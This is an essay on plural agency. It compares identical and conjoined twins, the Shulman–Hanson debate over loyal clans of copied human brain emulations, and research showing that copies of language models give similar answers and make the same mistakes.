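To explain shared agency, de Bres draws on the philosopher Bennett Helm, who holds that the members of a plural agent share both their ends and the cares that motivate them. Suppose two friends restore an old boat, one because she loves sailing and the other because he wants to sell it. They share the end of getting it afloat, but a good offer from a buyer would please him and dismay her. If they both cared about sailing it together, they would react to the offer in the same way. On de Bres's reading of Helm, the members of a plural agent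 also commit themselves to acting as a group and care about the group itself. De Bres and Julia were like this as children, when they wrote and illustrated a novel together and each could count on the other to join in any plan.

De Bres argues that two people who act this way for years come to identify with each other, and that the relationship becomes part of who each of them is. When one dies, the other loses the plural person they had formed together.

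She thinks this sharing comes in degrees and changes over time, because being a person is partly something that people do. She and Julia have lived in different countries for more than twenty years, and the boundary between them now blurs mainly on long holidays together. Once, when they were both short of time, she absent-mindedly offered to go to the toilet on Julia's behalf. She told Prospect that she might be exaggerating how far twins let their boundaries merge.

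De Bres also denies that she and Julia are simply the same person. If they were, punishing de Bres for a crime Julia had committed would be morally no different from punishing Julia, and de Bres would be the mother of Julia's child instead of its aunt. She rejects both conclusions, so her position is compatible with twins being separate agents who sometimes form a further agent together.

### Joint commitment without a common origin

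Plural agency is the most convincing part of de Bres's argument, but it does not depend on being twins. Butterfill quotes the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's view that joint commitments are all commitments "to emulate, as far as possible, a single body which does something." Two people have to make such a commitment themselves, even if they came from the same egg. Jack and Oskar, the Minnesota twins with opposed loyalties, had no joint project when they parted after their first meeting.

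Unrelated people can have the plural agency that Jack and Oskar lacked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Friendship* describes an argument by the philosophers Dean Cocking and Jeanette Kennett that friends can be very different. Friends do tend to grow more alike, but on this view the likeness is a result of the friendship, not what makes them friends. De Bres agrees that spouses, close friends, and parents and children can also share personhood, though less obviously than twins. So a common origin is neither sufficient nor necessary for plural agency. It may still help, since twins who grow up together have more time and reasons to form joint commitments than most people.

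Not every joint action needs a plural agent, either. Butterfill (2025) reviews three ways of explaining the shared intention behind acts such as walking together or playing a piano duet, and argues that each is right about some cases. Only one of the three involves plural subjects. The Powers sisters may speak in unison simply because they both want to tell a story and are used to telling it together.

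June and Jennifer Gibbons probably formed a plural agent in parts of their lives. Together they paid for June's book and committed their crimes. Before leaving Broadmoor they agreed to keep talking to people and not to fight.

Their silence is harder to classify. If both cared about keeping it, it was a joint policy. If June wanted to speak but was afraid of Jennifer, one agent was controlling another. An outsider would have seen the same two silent girls in either case. June's memory suggests a third possibility. She says they were "trapped in our twinship" and tried everything to separate. Two people can be stuck in an arrangement that both want to leave if neither will go first. Davies had the same impression from the way they drank their tea.

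### Grief after a twin's death

De Bres's claim about identity is hard to test, but studies of bereaved twins at least show how close many pairs are. In *Grief Intensity Following the Loss of a Twin and Other Relatives*, Segal and Bouchard (1993) surveyed 49 identical and 19 fraternal twins whose co-twins had died. The identical twins rated their grief for their twin as more intense than the fraternal twins did. On average, the twins surveyed also grieved more for their twin than for their parents, grandparents or other relatives.

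Segal and Bouchard had predicted this from kin selection, but emotional closeness and timing could produce the same result. Most people expect to outlive their parents and grandparents, but few expect to lose someone their own age while still young. Identical twins also made up 72% of the sample, so the comparison with other relatives mostly describes them.

A larger study gave more mixed results. Segal, Sussman and colleagues (2002), in *Monozygotic and Dizygotic Twins' Retrospective and Current Bereavement-related Behaviors*, surveyed 325 identical and 176 fraternal twins who had lost their co-twins. Some completed the Grief Experience Inventory, a standard questionnaire, about their past grief, and others about their current grief. Identical twins reported more grief than fraternal twins only when describing past grief. The difference may fade over time, or identical twins may remember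 their grief as worse than it was. Women reported more grief than men in both groups.

De Bres writes that surviving twins have the highest average scores on this inventory of anyone in the world. These two studies support the more modest conclusion that identical twins tend to grieve intensely, and probably more than fraternal twins do. Losing a twin may well feel like losing part of oneself, as June's remarks suggest. But the survivor can still make decisions, and now has to make them without the other's help.

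### The KaDeWe theft

De Bres's example of punishing the wrong twin has a counterpart in a real case. Early on 25 January 2009, three masked men slid down a rope from a skylight into KaDeWe, a luxury department store in Berlin, and stole jewellery and watches worth about $6.5 million, as ABC News' *Did These Twins Commit the Perfect Crime?* (2009) reports. They left behind a glove with a trace of sweat in it. When investigators compared the DNA with a national database, they found two matches, the 27-year-old identical twins Hassan and Abbas O. (German law kept their surname private.)

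Police arrested both brothers in February. The authorities released them on 18 March, before any trial (Time, 2009). The court concluded that at least one of them had taken part, but that "it has not been possible to determine which one." Both men had refused to cooperate with the police.

The arithmetic explains why the glove was not enough. Suppose that at least one brother was certainly involved, that nothing distinguished them, and that the chance that both were involved is q. Then the chance that Hassan was involved is:

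q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2

If only one brother could have taken part, q is 0 and the chance for each is 50%. There were three thieves, so both brothers could have been there, but even if q were 0.5, the chance for each would be only 75%. No court should convict a man when there is a one-in-four chance that he was not there.

The court was already sure that the pair was involved, but it still needed to know what each man had done. If sharing a genome made the brothers a single agent, it would not have needed to know this. Even if they had planned the crime together, the court would still have had to establish what each did. Time mentions a rape trial in Houston in which the DNA matched identical twins who had kidnapped the victim together, and the jury still could not reach a verdict. June and Jennifer Gibbons, by contrast, were both guilty because each had taken part, as their diaries recorded.

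The difficulty in Berlin was partly technical. The forensic scientist Jürgen Henke told Haas (2009), in *Die KaDeWe-Zwillinge und das perfekte Verbrechen*, that the standard test compared only twelve regions of the genome, which are the same in identical twins. Vice's *Why identical twins are a nightmare for the legal system* reports that newer, very expensive methods can find the rare mutations that distinguish one twin from the other. Such a test might have shown whose sweat was in the glove, but the sweat came from only one of the two men, whether or not a test could identify him.

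The court let both brothers go, but it did not have to treat them alike. With better evidence, it could have jailed one and sent the other home, which it could not have done with twins who shared a body.

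## Conjoined twins: one body and two wills

Conjoined twins have the same origin as other identical twins, but because their embryo did not fully divide, they also share tissue and go everywhere together. If ordinary twins are two agents only because they have separate bodies, conjoined twins should come closer to being a single agent.

### Chang and Eng Bunker

Chang and Eng Bunker, the original "Siamese twins", were born in Siam (now Thailand) in 1811. A short, flexible band of flesh joined them at the lower chest and linked their livers, but each had his own brain, heart and limbs. After touring America and Europe as a stage act, they bought land in North Carolina. In 1843 they married two sisters, Adelaide and Sarah Yates, and the two couples had 21 children between them.

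Chang was quick-tempered and drank heavily in later life, while his brother Eng was calmer, drank little and liked long games of poker. By most accounts, Chang's drinking did not make Eng drunk.

As their families grew, the brothers set up two households and alternated between them every three days. In his own house, each brother decided what the pair would do, and the other went along. They kept to this arrangement even in January 1874, when Chang had bronchitis. When the three days at his house ended, they travelled through the cold to Eng's. Chang died there soon afterwards, and Eng a few hours later.

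Under the rule, if Chang decided to chop wood, Eng would spend the morning beside the woodpile. But Eng still had his own decision to make, because he could have broken the agreement and refused to move. Each man wanted time at home with his own wife, and because they had separate homes, they could not both have what they wanted on the same night. The timetable was a joint policy, but they needed it only because they had different plans and had to be in the same place.

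### Abby and Brittany Hensel

Abby and Brittany Hensel, born in Minnesota in 1990, have two heads and one torso, with two arms and two legs between them. East Idaho News' *Conjoined Twins Say They Have a ‘Normal Life’* reports that Abby controls the right side and Brittany the left. Each has her own heart, stomach and spinal cord. Time's *The Most Intimate Bond* adds that they share a liver, a bladder and a reproductive tract but have distinct nervous systems. If someone tickles Abby's side, Brittany feels nothing, except along a narrow strip of their back. They also get hungry and sleepy at different times.

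Abby and Brittany Hensel each control one hand, so as infants they had to learn to clap together. They learned to walk at 15 months, with a lot of praise from adults. Abby cannot feel Brittany's foot touch the floor, but she can presumably feel their weight shift and time her own step to it. With enough practice, neither sister would have to think about the timing.

Time reports that when the twins were six, a visitor asked them what 10 plus 10 was. Brittany began counting on her fingers but needed Abby's cooperation to use the other hand, which Abby laid on the table. They counted fingers and toes and arrived at 19.

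As teenagers, Abby and Brittany typed messages together, one hand each, with little discussion. They wrote "I" when they agreed and used their names when they did not. They passed their driving test on their 16th birthday, according to LADbible (2024). Each had to take the test separately. Abby worked the pedals and the gear lever, Brittany worked the lights and indicators, and both steered. Their hands could pull the wheel in opposite directions, so each has to allow for what the other is doing.

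An observer could easily mistake Abby and Brittany's walking for the work of one mind. If one person controlled both legs, a decision to stop would stop both. When Brittany decides to stop, her leg stops, but Abby's stops only when Abby notices and responds. If they disagree about where to go, neither can get there alone, so they have to compromise.

The sisters can also do different things at once, such as eating and writing. They became teachers, and one can teach while the other watches the class. Only Abby married, in 2021, though both sisters live with the consequences of the marriage.

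Some philosophers think that the Hensels are two people in a single organism. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, whose use of the case Liao (2006) discusses in *The Organism View Defended*, stresses that each sister has her own private mental life and exclusive control over the limbs on her side. This is awkward for animalism, the view that each person is essentially a human organism, because there seem to be two people but only one organism. *Conjoined twinning & biological individuation* argues that twins like the Hensels do share a single human animal. Some animalists accept that the Hensels are therefore one person with two working brains. Even if they are right, counting organisms does not settle how many wills there are, because Abby can want to go left while Brittany wants to go right.

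### Krista and Tatiana Hogan

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in British Columbia in October 2006, are joined at the head. Each has her own torso, arms and legs, so they share much less of their bodies than the Hensels. But a thin band of tissue, which their neurosurgeon named a thalamic bridge, appears to connect their brains. It runs between their thalami, the hubs through which most sensory signals pass. In The Walrus' *How Conjoined Twins Are Making Scientists Question the Concept of Self*, their mother, Felicia Hogan, says that when the girls were about 18 months old, doctors said separating them would harm or kill one of them.

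*Fetal MRI findings in conjoined twin pregnancies* cites a review that found some fusion of brain tissue in about 30% of twins joined at the head. A link between the thalami is much rarer. The journalist Dominus (2011) reports in *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* that several neuroscientists who saw a single scan hesitated to confirm the exact anatomy, although many thought the brains were probably connected.

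The most informative test was done when the twins were two. Their neurosurgeon covered Krista's eyes, attached electrodes to her scalp and flashed a strobe light at Tatiana. The electrodes recorded a strong response from the back of Krista's head, where the brain processes vision, and the test gave the same result when the surgeon swapped the twins' roles. The surgeon did not publish the results. Scalp electrodes are also poor at locating activity, and because the twins share a skull, some of the signal might have spread from the other twin's brain. The test supports a connection between the twins' brains but does not show that Krista saw the light.

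In a later, less formal test, when the girls were four, their neurologist handed Tatiana a toy turkey where Krista could not see it and asked Krista what it was. After a pause, Krista said, "Robin?" The neurologist thought this was remarkably close. David Carmel, a neuroscientist, suggested to Dominus that a twin might feel tiny movements in her sister's body and guess from them, and one nearly correct answer cannot rule that out.

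The other evidence comes from the family, journalists and two documentaries by Judith Pyke. Family members say that one twin laughs at television images that only the other can see. In the films, each twin, with her own eyes covered, can tell where someone is touching her sister. Their mother says that Tatiana can see through both of Krista's eyes, and Krista through one of Tatiana's. Dominus saw Krista gulp juice and Tatiana put a hand to her own chest and say "Whoa!" At other times, the connection seemed to fail.

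These stories differ between accounts. In Dominus's version, Krista likes ketchup and Tatiana tries to scrape the taste off her own tongue. In the philosopher Cochrane's *A case of shared consciousness* (2020), Tatiana enjoys ketchup and Krista tries to stop her. Mind Hacks' *best of both worlds* (2010) warns that the special abilities parents report in their children often vanish in formal tests. By 2022, no one had done a controlled study of the twins.

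The twins say they can talk to each other in their heads, and a simple experiment could test this. Cochrane proposes asking them to agree silently on a number between one and a thousand and then say it together. But two strangers might both pick 1 or 1,000 because those numbers stand out. A better test would show one twin a random number and ask the other to name it. A guess would be right only about once in a thousand tries, though the experimenters would have to prevent the twins from signalling by touch.

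### Shared limbs and separate wishes

According to one of the documentaries, brain scans indicated that Tatiana's brain processes signals from both her own arms, her own right leg and Krista's right arm, and that Krista's processes signals from both her own legs, her own left arm and Tatiana's left leg. The film does not specify whether these signals carry sensation, commands to move or both.

In daily life, each twin also seems able to move all her own limbs. Cochrane concludes that both may control Krista's right arm and Tatiana's left leg. Such a limb raises a harder question than the Hensels' case does, because two people could send commands to the same muscles. If both twins moved Krista's arm towards a cup, one decision might have been enough, or there might have been two that happened to agree. Nobody has reported what happens when they try to move it in different directions.

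The scans also complicate some of the evidence for shared sensation. In one scene, a neurologist touches Tatiana's left foot and Krista says, "I can feel that." But that is the leg that reportedly sends signals to Krista's brain, so Krista may have been feeling a foot that is partly hers rather than sharing Tatiana's sensation.

The twins often move together without speaking. Dominus watched them silently drag a bench to the bathroom sink. This may be partly because they have learned to give way, since their family often reminds them to compromise. Their mother believes they have a private system for deciding whose turn it is to choose where they go. If so, they take turns as the Bunkers did, but each turn is much shorter.

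When Krista and Tatiana disagree, there is little doubt that they are two agents. At a restaurant, Krista bit into a chicken finger and Tatiana began to cry that it was "too yucky". Krista, who liked it, tried to push it into Tatiana's mouth. Tatiana crawled under the table, sobbing that she was getting out of there, while Krista pulled her back with her neck. If Tatiana could taste the chicken, the same mouthful made one sister want more and the other want to escape. When they hit each other, each reaches for her own cheek, but the shared pain does not always stop the fight.

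The neuroscientist Peter Freed compared the twins to two banks whose secretaries pass each other memos without their bosses' permission. Each boss receives information meant for the other but still makes decisions for only one bank.

### Whether two people can share one experience

Suppose Krista hurts her arm and both twins feel pain. They may be feeling a single pain, or each may be feeling her own pain from the same injury. Cochrane calls the first possibility sharing and the second divergence.

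He largely rules out a third possibility, that the twins have a single consciousness. They have different personalities, and one can sleep while the other is awake. A sceptic could reply that one consciousness might contain two personalities. The better evidence is that each twin can move some limbs that the other cannot, because a person who feels in control of an arm has a different experience from one who doesn't.

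Deciding between sharing and divergence is much harder. The twins might describe a pain identically because one brain copied the other's signal accurately, or differently because one twin is attending more closely to a pain they share. In principle, changing the basic quality of one twin's pain without changing the other's would prove there were two pains, but neuroscientists have no way to do this.

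Cochrane therefore argues from how brains work in general:

1. The brain has no central place where everything becomes conscious, so each aspect of an experience occurs where the brain processes it.
2. Important stages of pain processing take place in the thalamus or before it.
3. When Krista hurts her arm, the signal goes through these stages in her brain before it reaches Tatiana's.
4. Both twins therefore draw on the same processing, and the part of the pain that occurs there is one experience belonging to two people.

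The twins' experiences could still differ overall. Two listeners might share the note D, but one might hear it with F sharp, as part of a major chord, and the other with F natural, as part of a minor chord.

The first step is the most disputed. On some theories, a signal becomes conscious only by interacting with other parts of the brain. The twins have mostly separate brains, so they could share an unconscious signal that then causes a separate pain in each of them. Cochrane replies that these interactions could make the signal conscious without copying its content to a new place. But he concedes that if consciousness consists entirely in combining information across a whole brain, the twins cannot share it. His argument makes sharing a serious possibility, but it depends on his view of how signals become conscious and on informal evidence that the bridge carries pain.

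With her eyes covered, Krista seemed able to say that Tatiana was looking at a toy pony. Suppose there was only one visual experience, located in Tatiana's brain, and the bridge between their brains made Krista aware of it. In *Introspective Misidentification*, the philosopher Langland-Hassan argues that the experience could still belong to Tatiana alone, particularly if Krista's access to such experiences was brief and unreliable. Krista might then think "I am having an experience of a pony" and be wrong only about whose experience it was.

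Many philosophers have thought that a person can mistake an itch for a pain but cannot feel a pain and be wrong about whose it is. Langland-Hassan claims only that this second mistake is logically possible, and no report shows that the Hogans have made it.

The idea is less plausible for pain than for sight. If Krista feels Tatiana's toothache, a dentist has reason to treat it for Krista's sake as well, which suggests that the pain is also Krista's. Langland-Hassan answers that people have a duty to relieve any pain that someone feels, whether or not that person owns it. This duty would protect Krista, but if it applies regardless of who owns the pain, then "owning" a pain means little.

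Kang (2022) argues in *Shared consciousness and asymmetry* that even if the twins share experiences, each would still know her own mind in a special way. In one of the films, both twins cry over a headache. Cochrane thinks the headache began with Tatiana, but Kang thinks it was Krista's, because the twin who says "My sister has a headache" also seems to say "Don't touch my sister" when their grandfather touches Krista.

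On Kang's account, Tatiana knows that she herself is in pain simply by feeling it. To know that Krista is in pain too, she also has to rely on her past experience that their pains usually go together. But one twin can be in pain when the other is not. When Tatiana fell on her bottom while sledging, Krista said that she had felt it but it had not hurt, and that she had cried because her sister was hurt.

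### Connection and common origin

The three pairs are useful to compare because in each, the twins came from one egg, grew up in one family and were always in the same place. The Bunkers and the Hensels are clearly two agents in each pair, but with the Hogans there is real doubt about who feels a touch or moves an arm. If common origin determined the number of agents, they should be equally easy to count in all three pairs.

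The important difference between the Hensels and the Hogans is that the Hogans' brains are connected. The amount of body each pair shares does not explain the contrast, since the Hensels share a torso and a pair of legs, while the Hogans have two full sets of limbs. Even so, the Hogans' connection seems to carry sensations much more than decisions, and their quarrels show that they still have separate wishes. *When Two Become One* defines a mind merger as the combination of originally distinct minds into a unified one, and the Hogans fall well short of that.

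The two halves of an ordinary brain also have a common origin, and a thick band of nerve fibres helps them work together. When surgeons cut this band to treat severe epilepsy, the patient usually still feels and acts like one person, although one hand may occasionally work against the other. The halves remain connected in other ways, including through the body and deeper parts of the brain, so there may be no exact amount of connection at which two agents become one.

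Cochrane suggests that two people who had conscious access to everything in each other's brains would have a single consciousness. If the Hogans' bridge grew until neither could form a wish or a plan apart from the other, they might become one agent, although their origin would not have changed.

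## Copied human minds: the dispute between Carl Shulman and Robin Hanson

The Hogans are more closely connected than other identical twins, but no more alike. Two software copies of a person's mind, by contrast, would run as separate programs but at first be exactly alike, including in their memories and plans. Carl Shulman, who in 2010 was a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI, argued that such copies could act together far more closely than any human group. The economist Robin Hanson thinks Shulman overestimated how much their similarity would help them do this.

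### Whole brain emulation

Both men were writing about whole brain emulation, a technology that does not yet exist for humans. A scanner would record one person's brain in fine detail, and a computer would run a working model of it. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish this from a simulation, which only has to produce the right outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate her style well, but if a friend asked about a childhood event the diary left out, the model would probably make something up. An emulation would reproduce the processes that store the memory, so it could recall the event or report that it had forgotten.

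Progress so far is mostly in worms, flies and young fish. The largest piece of human brain that Zanichelli and colleagues list as mapped down to its synapses (the connections between nerve cells) is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* (2026) describes a full map of this kind as far beyond what is technically and economically feasible, so everything Shulman and Hanson say about copied people is a prediction.

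Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, described how a technician would copy an emulated brain by reading its state and writing it into a second computer. The two minds would be identical at first, then diverge as their experiences differed. Unlike twins, two fresh copies would have the same first-person memories, and would give the same answer to any question they faced in the same circumstances.

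Hanson expected some families of copies to be very loyal and others to fight constantly. He also thought that a copy with a million duplicates would try hard to be different, and supported this by claiming that identical twins who live together are much less alike than those who grow up apart. But the Minnesota study found the two groups about equally alike in personality, so twins are poor evidence that copies would want to stand out, though copies still might.

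### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. He argues that economic competition would favour such groups:

1. Emulations would be much more productive if employers could copy and delete them freely.
2. Members of a superorganism would accept deletion, whereas "self-concerned individuals would prefer to escape".
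3. Cheap copying would push wages down towards the cost of running the computers. Even a modest advantage would then let one group outbid the others for hardware.
4. Superorganisms would therefore come to make up most of the population, unless governments managed to prevent it.

The gain in the first step comes from saving an emulation when it is rested and alert, starting a fresh copy for each short task, and deleting that copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold. An emulation that worked eight hours a day and slept or relaxed for the rest would occupy a computer for 24 hours to do eight hours' work. Fresh copies working in turn could use all 24 hours, tripling the output even before counting their better concentration. Employers could also try different training methods on thousands of copies, use the best performers as the template for the next generation,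 and delete the rest.

Some people already hold views that might make them willing to take part. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that psychological continuity, not personal identity, is what matters in survival. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built a functionally identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought the person would die. Shulman admits that the question was about a replacement, not a copy who exists alongside the original. Others might think that deletion was death and accept it anyway, as a soldier may die for her country.

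Even someone who cared only about her own future selves would have a reason to make them loyal to each other. Suppose A is about to become two copies, B and C, and cares about both equally. If B can give up one hour of computing time so that C gains three, A wants B to do it, but B will refuse if it cares only about itself. A will therefore want to make each copy value the other as much as itself, either before or after she creates them. The calculation resembles Hamilton's rule for identical twins, except that A chooses the result instead of leaving it to natural selection.

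Shulman proposes several ways to keep copies loyal. The group would test a saved version of an emulation with exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, and inspect its software directly. Every copy made from that version would start with the same motives. The copies would also consent to being deleted after a limited time, so that fresh copies could replace them before experience changed their values. He imagines whole armies and police forces made up of such copies, and thinks they might make a stable world government possible, whether benevolent or tyrannical.

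The time limit would probably keep the copies similar. If small random differences simply add up, the typical gap between two copies grows with the square root of time, so deleting them after one day instead of 100 would keep them about ten times closer. But a group needs such a limit only if its members would otherwise grow apart, and it needs members who consent to deletion because others might value their own survival. Shulman's superorganism would therefore be a plural agent, and he relies on selection, testing and short lives to keep its members united.

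### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied in October 2011 in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He accepts that copies trained for the same work could more easily share values and so would coordinate a bit better, but he doubts that this would produce anything like Shulman's superorganisms on a large scale.

One reason is that people can have the same values and still coordinate badly. Suppose two copies run into a burning house to save a child who is in one of two bedrooms. If each picks a room at random, they will search the same one half the time. If they reason identically from the same information, they will always search the same one. Similarity helped twins in the games where they had to match, but here it makes coordination worse. The copies need a signal or an agreed rule, which shared values don't provide.

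Hanson also thinks it would be hard to keep the copies' values the same. He suspects Shulman pictures values as a small file that every copy can carry, whereas they may be hard to separate from the rest of a large mind. A copy who spends a year negotiating contracts learns whom to distrust, and may come to care about different things. In *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, an online discussion of the reply, a critic objected that the parts of an advanced civilisation would constantly share what they knew, so they would not evolve independently. Hanson answered that he meant only that nobody could perfectly predict one part from the others.

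Frequent deletion would limit this drift, but it would also erase what the copies had learned. Hanson points out that copies who adapt to different jobs may be impossible to merge into one mind with all their skills. A group that keeps only one version must then use its best all-rounder, who may be much worse at each job than a specialist. Shulman allows for saving a new version once a copy has learned a task. That would preserve the skill, but a group with a hundred specialists would have a hundred versions to test and keep loyal. This is Hanson's most persuasive objection, because the experience that makes a copy valuable also makes it differ from the others.

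Finally, Hanson thinks contracts, property and trade could achieve most of the gains. Before copying, an emulation could agree that the new copy would start with certain resources and that the copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for its computer. Society would need property law anyway, to stop one person's copies from robbing or enslaving another's, so applying the same law within a family of copies would take little extra effort. Competition would still favour people who accepted such terms peacefully, but they would not need to be devoted to a group.

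In *Cooperate or Specialize*, a separate Overcoming Bias post, Hanson adds that organisations often give up cooperation on purpose. Industrial economies weakened family clans because clans favoured their own members and discouraged people from moving to new cities and jobs. Copies of one person would have stronger reasons to help each other than relatives have, so he expects future firms to avoid relying on any one set of copies.

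### Copy clans and human clones

Hanson returned to these families of copies in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), where he calls emulations "ems". Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) explains that most ems would be copies of a few exceptionally productive people. The copies of each person would form a clan, which could borrow money, bear legal liability and have political representatives.

In *Hanson's Predictions*, on the blog Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan quotes a passage about how these copies would see themselves. Hanson expects copies who make a plan and then split up to carry it out to feel that they are the same person. Copies who openly disagree would be more likely to see themselves as different people. Clans might therefore discourage open disagreement and emphasise their members' early memories and common mental style over their recent opinions.

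A plan made before the split would give copies something twins lack, because one person's decision would guide both copies. But it would cover only what that person had foreseen. If one copy found the road closed, she would have to make a new decision without the other knowing. Hanson's prediction also ties the feeling of unity to agreement rather than origin, since copies come from the same person whether or not they quarrel.

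Caplan rejects the premise. He expects ems to be robot-like and to identify with their human owners' interests, so they would have little reason to form clans. If he is right, copies might well share a goal, but they would share it equally with unrelated ems who had the same owner.

In *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, the essayist Gwern complains that science fiction treats human clones like copied software, when they are identical twins born at different times. Gwern imagines a world where all or most people reproduce by cloning. Members of a clone clan would have similar intelligence and personalities and be deeply loyal, even volunteering for painful experiments to benefit later generations. Yet Gwern expects "considerable within-clan disagreement" about politics and religion, because these values are less heritable.

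The research on twins only partly supports this. Identical twins raised together are at least as alike in conservatism and religious values as in personality. But even they would agree on only about 70% of political questions that divide the public evenly. Two random members of a clan split 82 to 18 on such a question would agree just as often, so a thousand clones could include 180 dissenters. Two new emulations of the same mind would have no such disagreements at first, though they could develop them later.

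Both kinds of clan would also raise the problem of the KaDeWe twins on a larger scale. Gwern suggests that clone societies might need collective punishment. Hanson suggested in 1994 that the law could hold all copies responsible for what any one of them did, and that families could insure themselves against the fines. Either rule might deter crime by giving members a reason to watch one another, which they would not need to do if they were a single agent.

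### A request to accept deletion

Suppose Nora, an emulated engineer, makes a copy of herself so that both can work on a flood barrier. An hour later, the project can afford computing time for only one of them. The manager asks the second Nora to accept deletion so that the first can continue.

If she most wants the barrier to protect the town, she can agree, because the first Nora wants the same outcome and can finish the work. If she most wants to go on living herself, she will refuse. The first Nora's goal is also "that I survive", but her "I" refers to someone else. Because the two are almost perfectly alike, the first would also have refused if the manager had asked her.

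Nora's beliefs about survival can turn one kind of goal into the other. If she thinks she survives as long as anyone carries on her memories and character, either copy's survival will satisfy both. On this view, if one copy is deleted an hour after the split, Nora loses only that hour. Hanson compares this to being too drunk to remember a party. The comparison is less comforting after ten years apart, when deletion would erase a decade of one Nora's life, including friendships the other never had.

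A contract like the one Hanson proposes could help if both copies want to live. Before copying herself, Nora could agree that a coin toss would decide which copy continued. She might think an even chance was fair, but the copy who lost would have a strong reason to break the agreement. She might also have misjudged how she would feel. *Your Clone Wants to Kill You Because You Assumed Too Much* warns that people predict their own reactions badly in unfamiliar situations. Its author expected to hate managing people but enjoyed it. The contract would therefore need someone with the power to switch off the losing copy's computer.

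The same difficulty arises in a retirement scheme that Slate Star Codex describes. Thousands of copies pool their savings, and on the day they retire, all but one, chosen at random, disappear. The survivor gets thousands of times what she could have saved alone. The scheme suits the copies well if each wants one of them to have a comfortable old age, but if each wants it for herself, almost all of them will want to back out after the draw.

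Hanson expects copies to accept their ends calmly. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review in Reason, describes a huge potential source of conflict, because every copy would be fully aware and have its own identity. Hanson and Shulman both answer that people who didn't mind deletion would be copied most and would soon outnumber the rest. That is plausible, but the copies would then be willing because the person they came from was willing, and copying someone who was afraid to die would produce two people who were afraid to die.

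Even two Noras who cared only about the barrier could fail to build it. If the manager wrote to both at once asking for a volunteer, each might delete herself, thinking the other could finish the job.

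## Copies of one language model: how much more alike than twins

AI companies run many copies of one language model at once, whereas nobody can yet copy a human mind. Researchers can ask these copies the same question, change a single line of what one of them reads, and count how often they still agree, an experiment nobody can run on twins.

### What copies share

| | Identical twins | Copies of one model |
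|---|---|---|
| Genome or weights | Almost the same genome, with about five early mutations between co-twins on average | Exactly the same weights |
| Upbringing or training | Usually the same home, but separate experiences from birth | One course of training, finished before the copies start running |
| Memory | Separate | No memory of other copies' conversations, unless the developer gives them shared notes |
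| Present context | Always different, because twins have separate bodies | Anything from word-for-word the same to completely different |
| Communication | Speech, gesture and years of practice | Only the messages and files that pass between them |
| What can be reset | Nothing | An operator can return a copy to an earlier point in a conversation and run it again |

Resetting is especially useful for research because it lets a researcher run the second of two model copies again without the first. Researchers can't do this with twins. When the separated twins Herbert and Nicholas both developed schizophrenia, nobody could tell whether Nicholas would have fallen ill if Herbert had stayed well.

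Even copies with the same context soon write different things. A model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose two copies pick the same token 99% of the time. The chance that their first 100 tokens are identical is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and for 1,000 tokens it is about one in 23,000. After the first difference, their contexts differ too, because each copy's context includes the text it has written.

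### Meanings of "the same AI"

People may call two AIs "the same" because they have the same weights, context, memory or goals. Two AIs often share some of these but not others.

Suppose one copy writes a program and the operator then asks for a list of the program's faults. If the operator asks in the same conversation, the critic has read everything the author wrote, including its reasons for taking a shortcut. If the operator gives the program to a fresh copy, the critic has the same weights but sees only the program.

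AIs with different weights can share memory. Models from two companies could carry out a plan over weeks if they read and updated the same notes, which two copies of one model could not do without shared notes. Shared goals don't depend on shared weights either. An operator can tell two copies to argue opposite sides of a debate, or reward two unrelated models for fixing the same fault.

Even "the same weights" is ambiguous, because developers often train a finished model further for different purposes. The resulting models share an origin but no longer have identical weights.

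Some AI researchers think a clonal aspen grove is a better comparison than any human case. Pando, a grove in Utah, has about 47,000 genetically identical trunks growing from one root system, and cutting one down leaves the others standing. A model's weights resemble the genome, and memory shared between copies resembles the roots. A cutting planted elsewhere would have Pando's genome but not its roots, and a branch grafted on from another aspen would have its roots but not its genome. The comparison is a good reason not to expect one correct count, but trees make no decisions, so it can't show how many agents there are.

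### Similar answers and shared mistakes

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer 100 open-ended questions 50 times each. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to one question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family, asked for a motto for a self-help page, both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

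Part of this similarity comes from the questions, because any two metaphors about time will be short sentences about time. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same question still scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study passed that mark two to three times as often, so the models seem to repeat ideas. But neither team collected answers from people, who might also repeat each other a good deal.

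Schaeffer and colleagues also sorted 750 metaphors about time, from 15 models, by what each compared time to. Of the 617 answers that offered just one metaphor, 85% used a river. Two of these answers drawn at random would both use a river about 72% of the time (0.85 × 0.85), even though the models came from three companies. If two copies of one model both write about rivers, their identical weights may explain little of the match.

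Models also make the same mistakes. On a question with four options, two random wrong guesses would match a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two related Llama models chose the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, did so on more than 99%. More accurate models tended to agree more often when both were wrong.

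A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters make. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question about Colombian law incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Copies of one model would probably be even worse at catching each other's errors.

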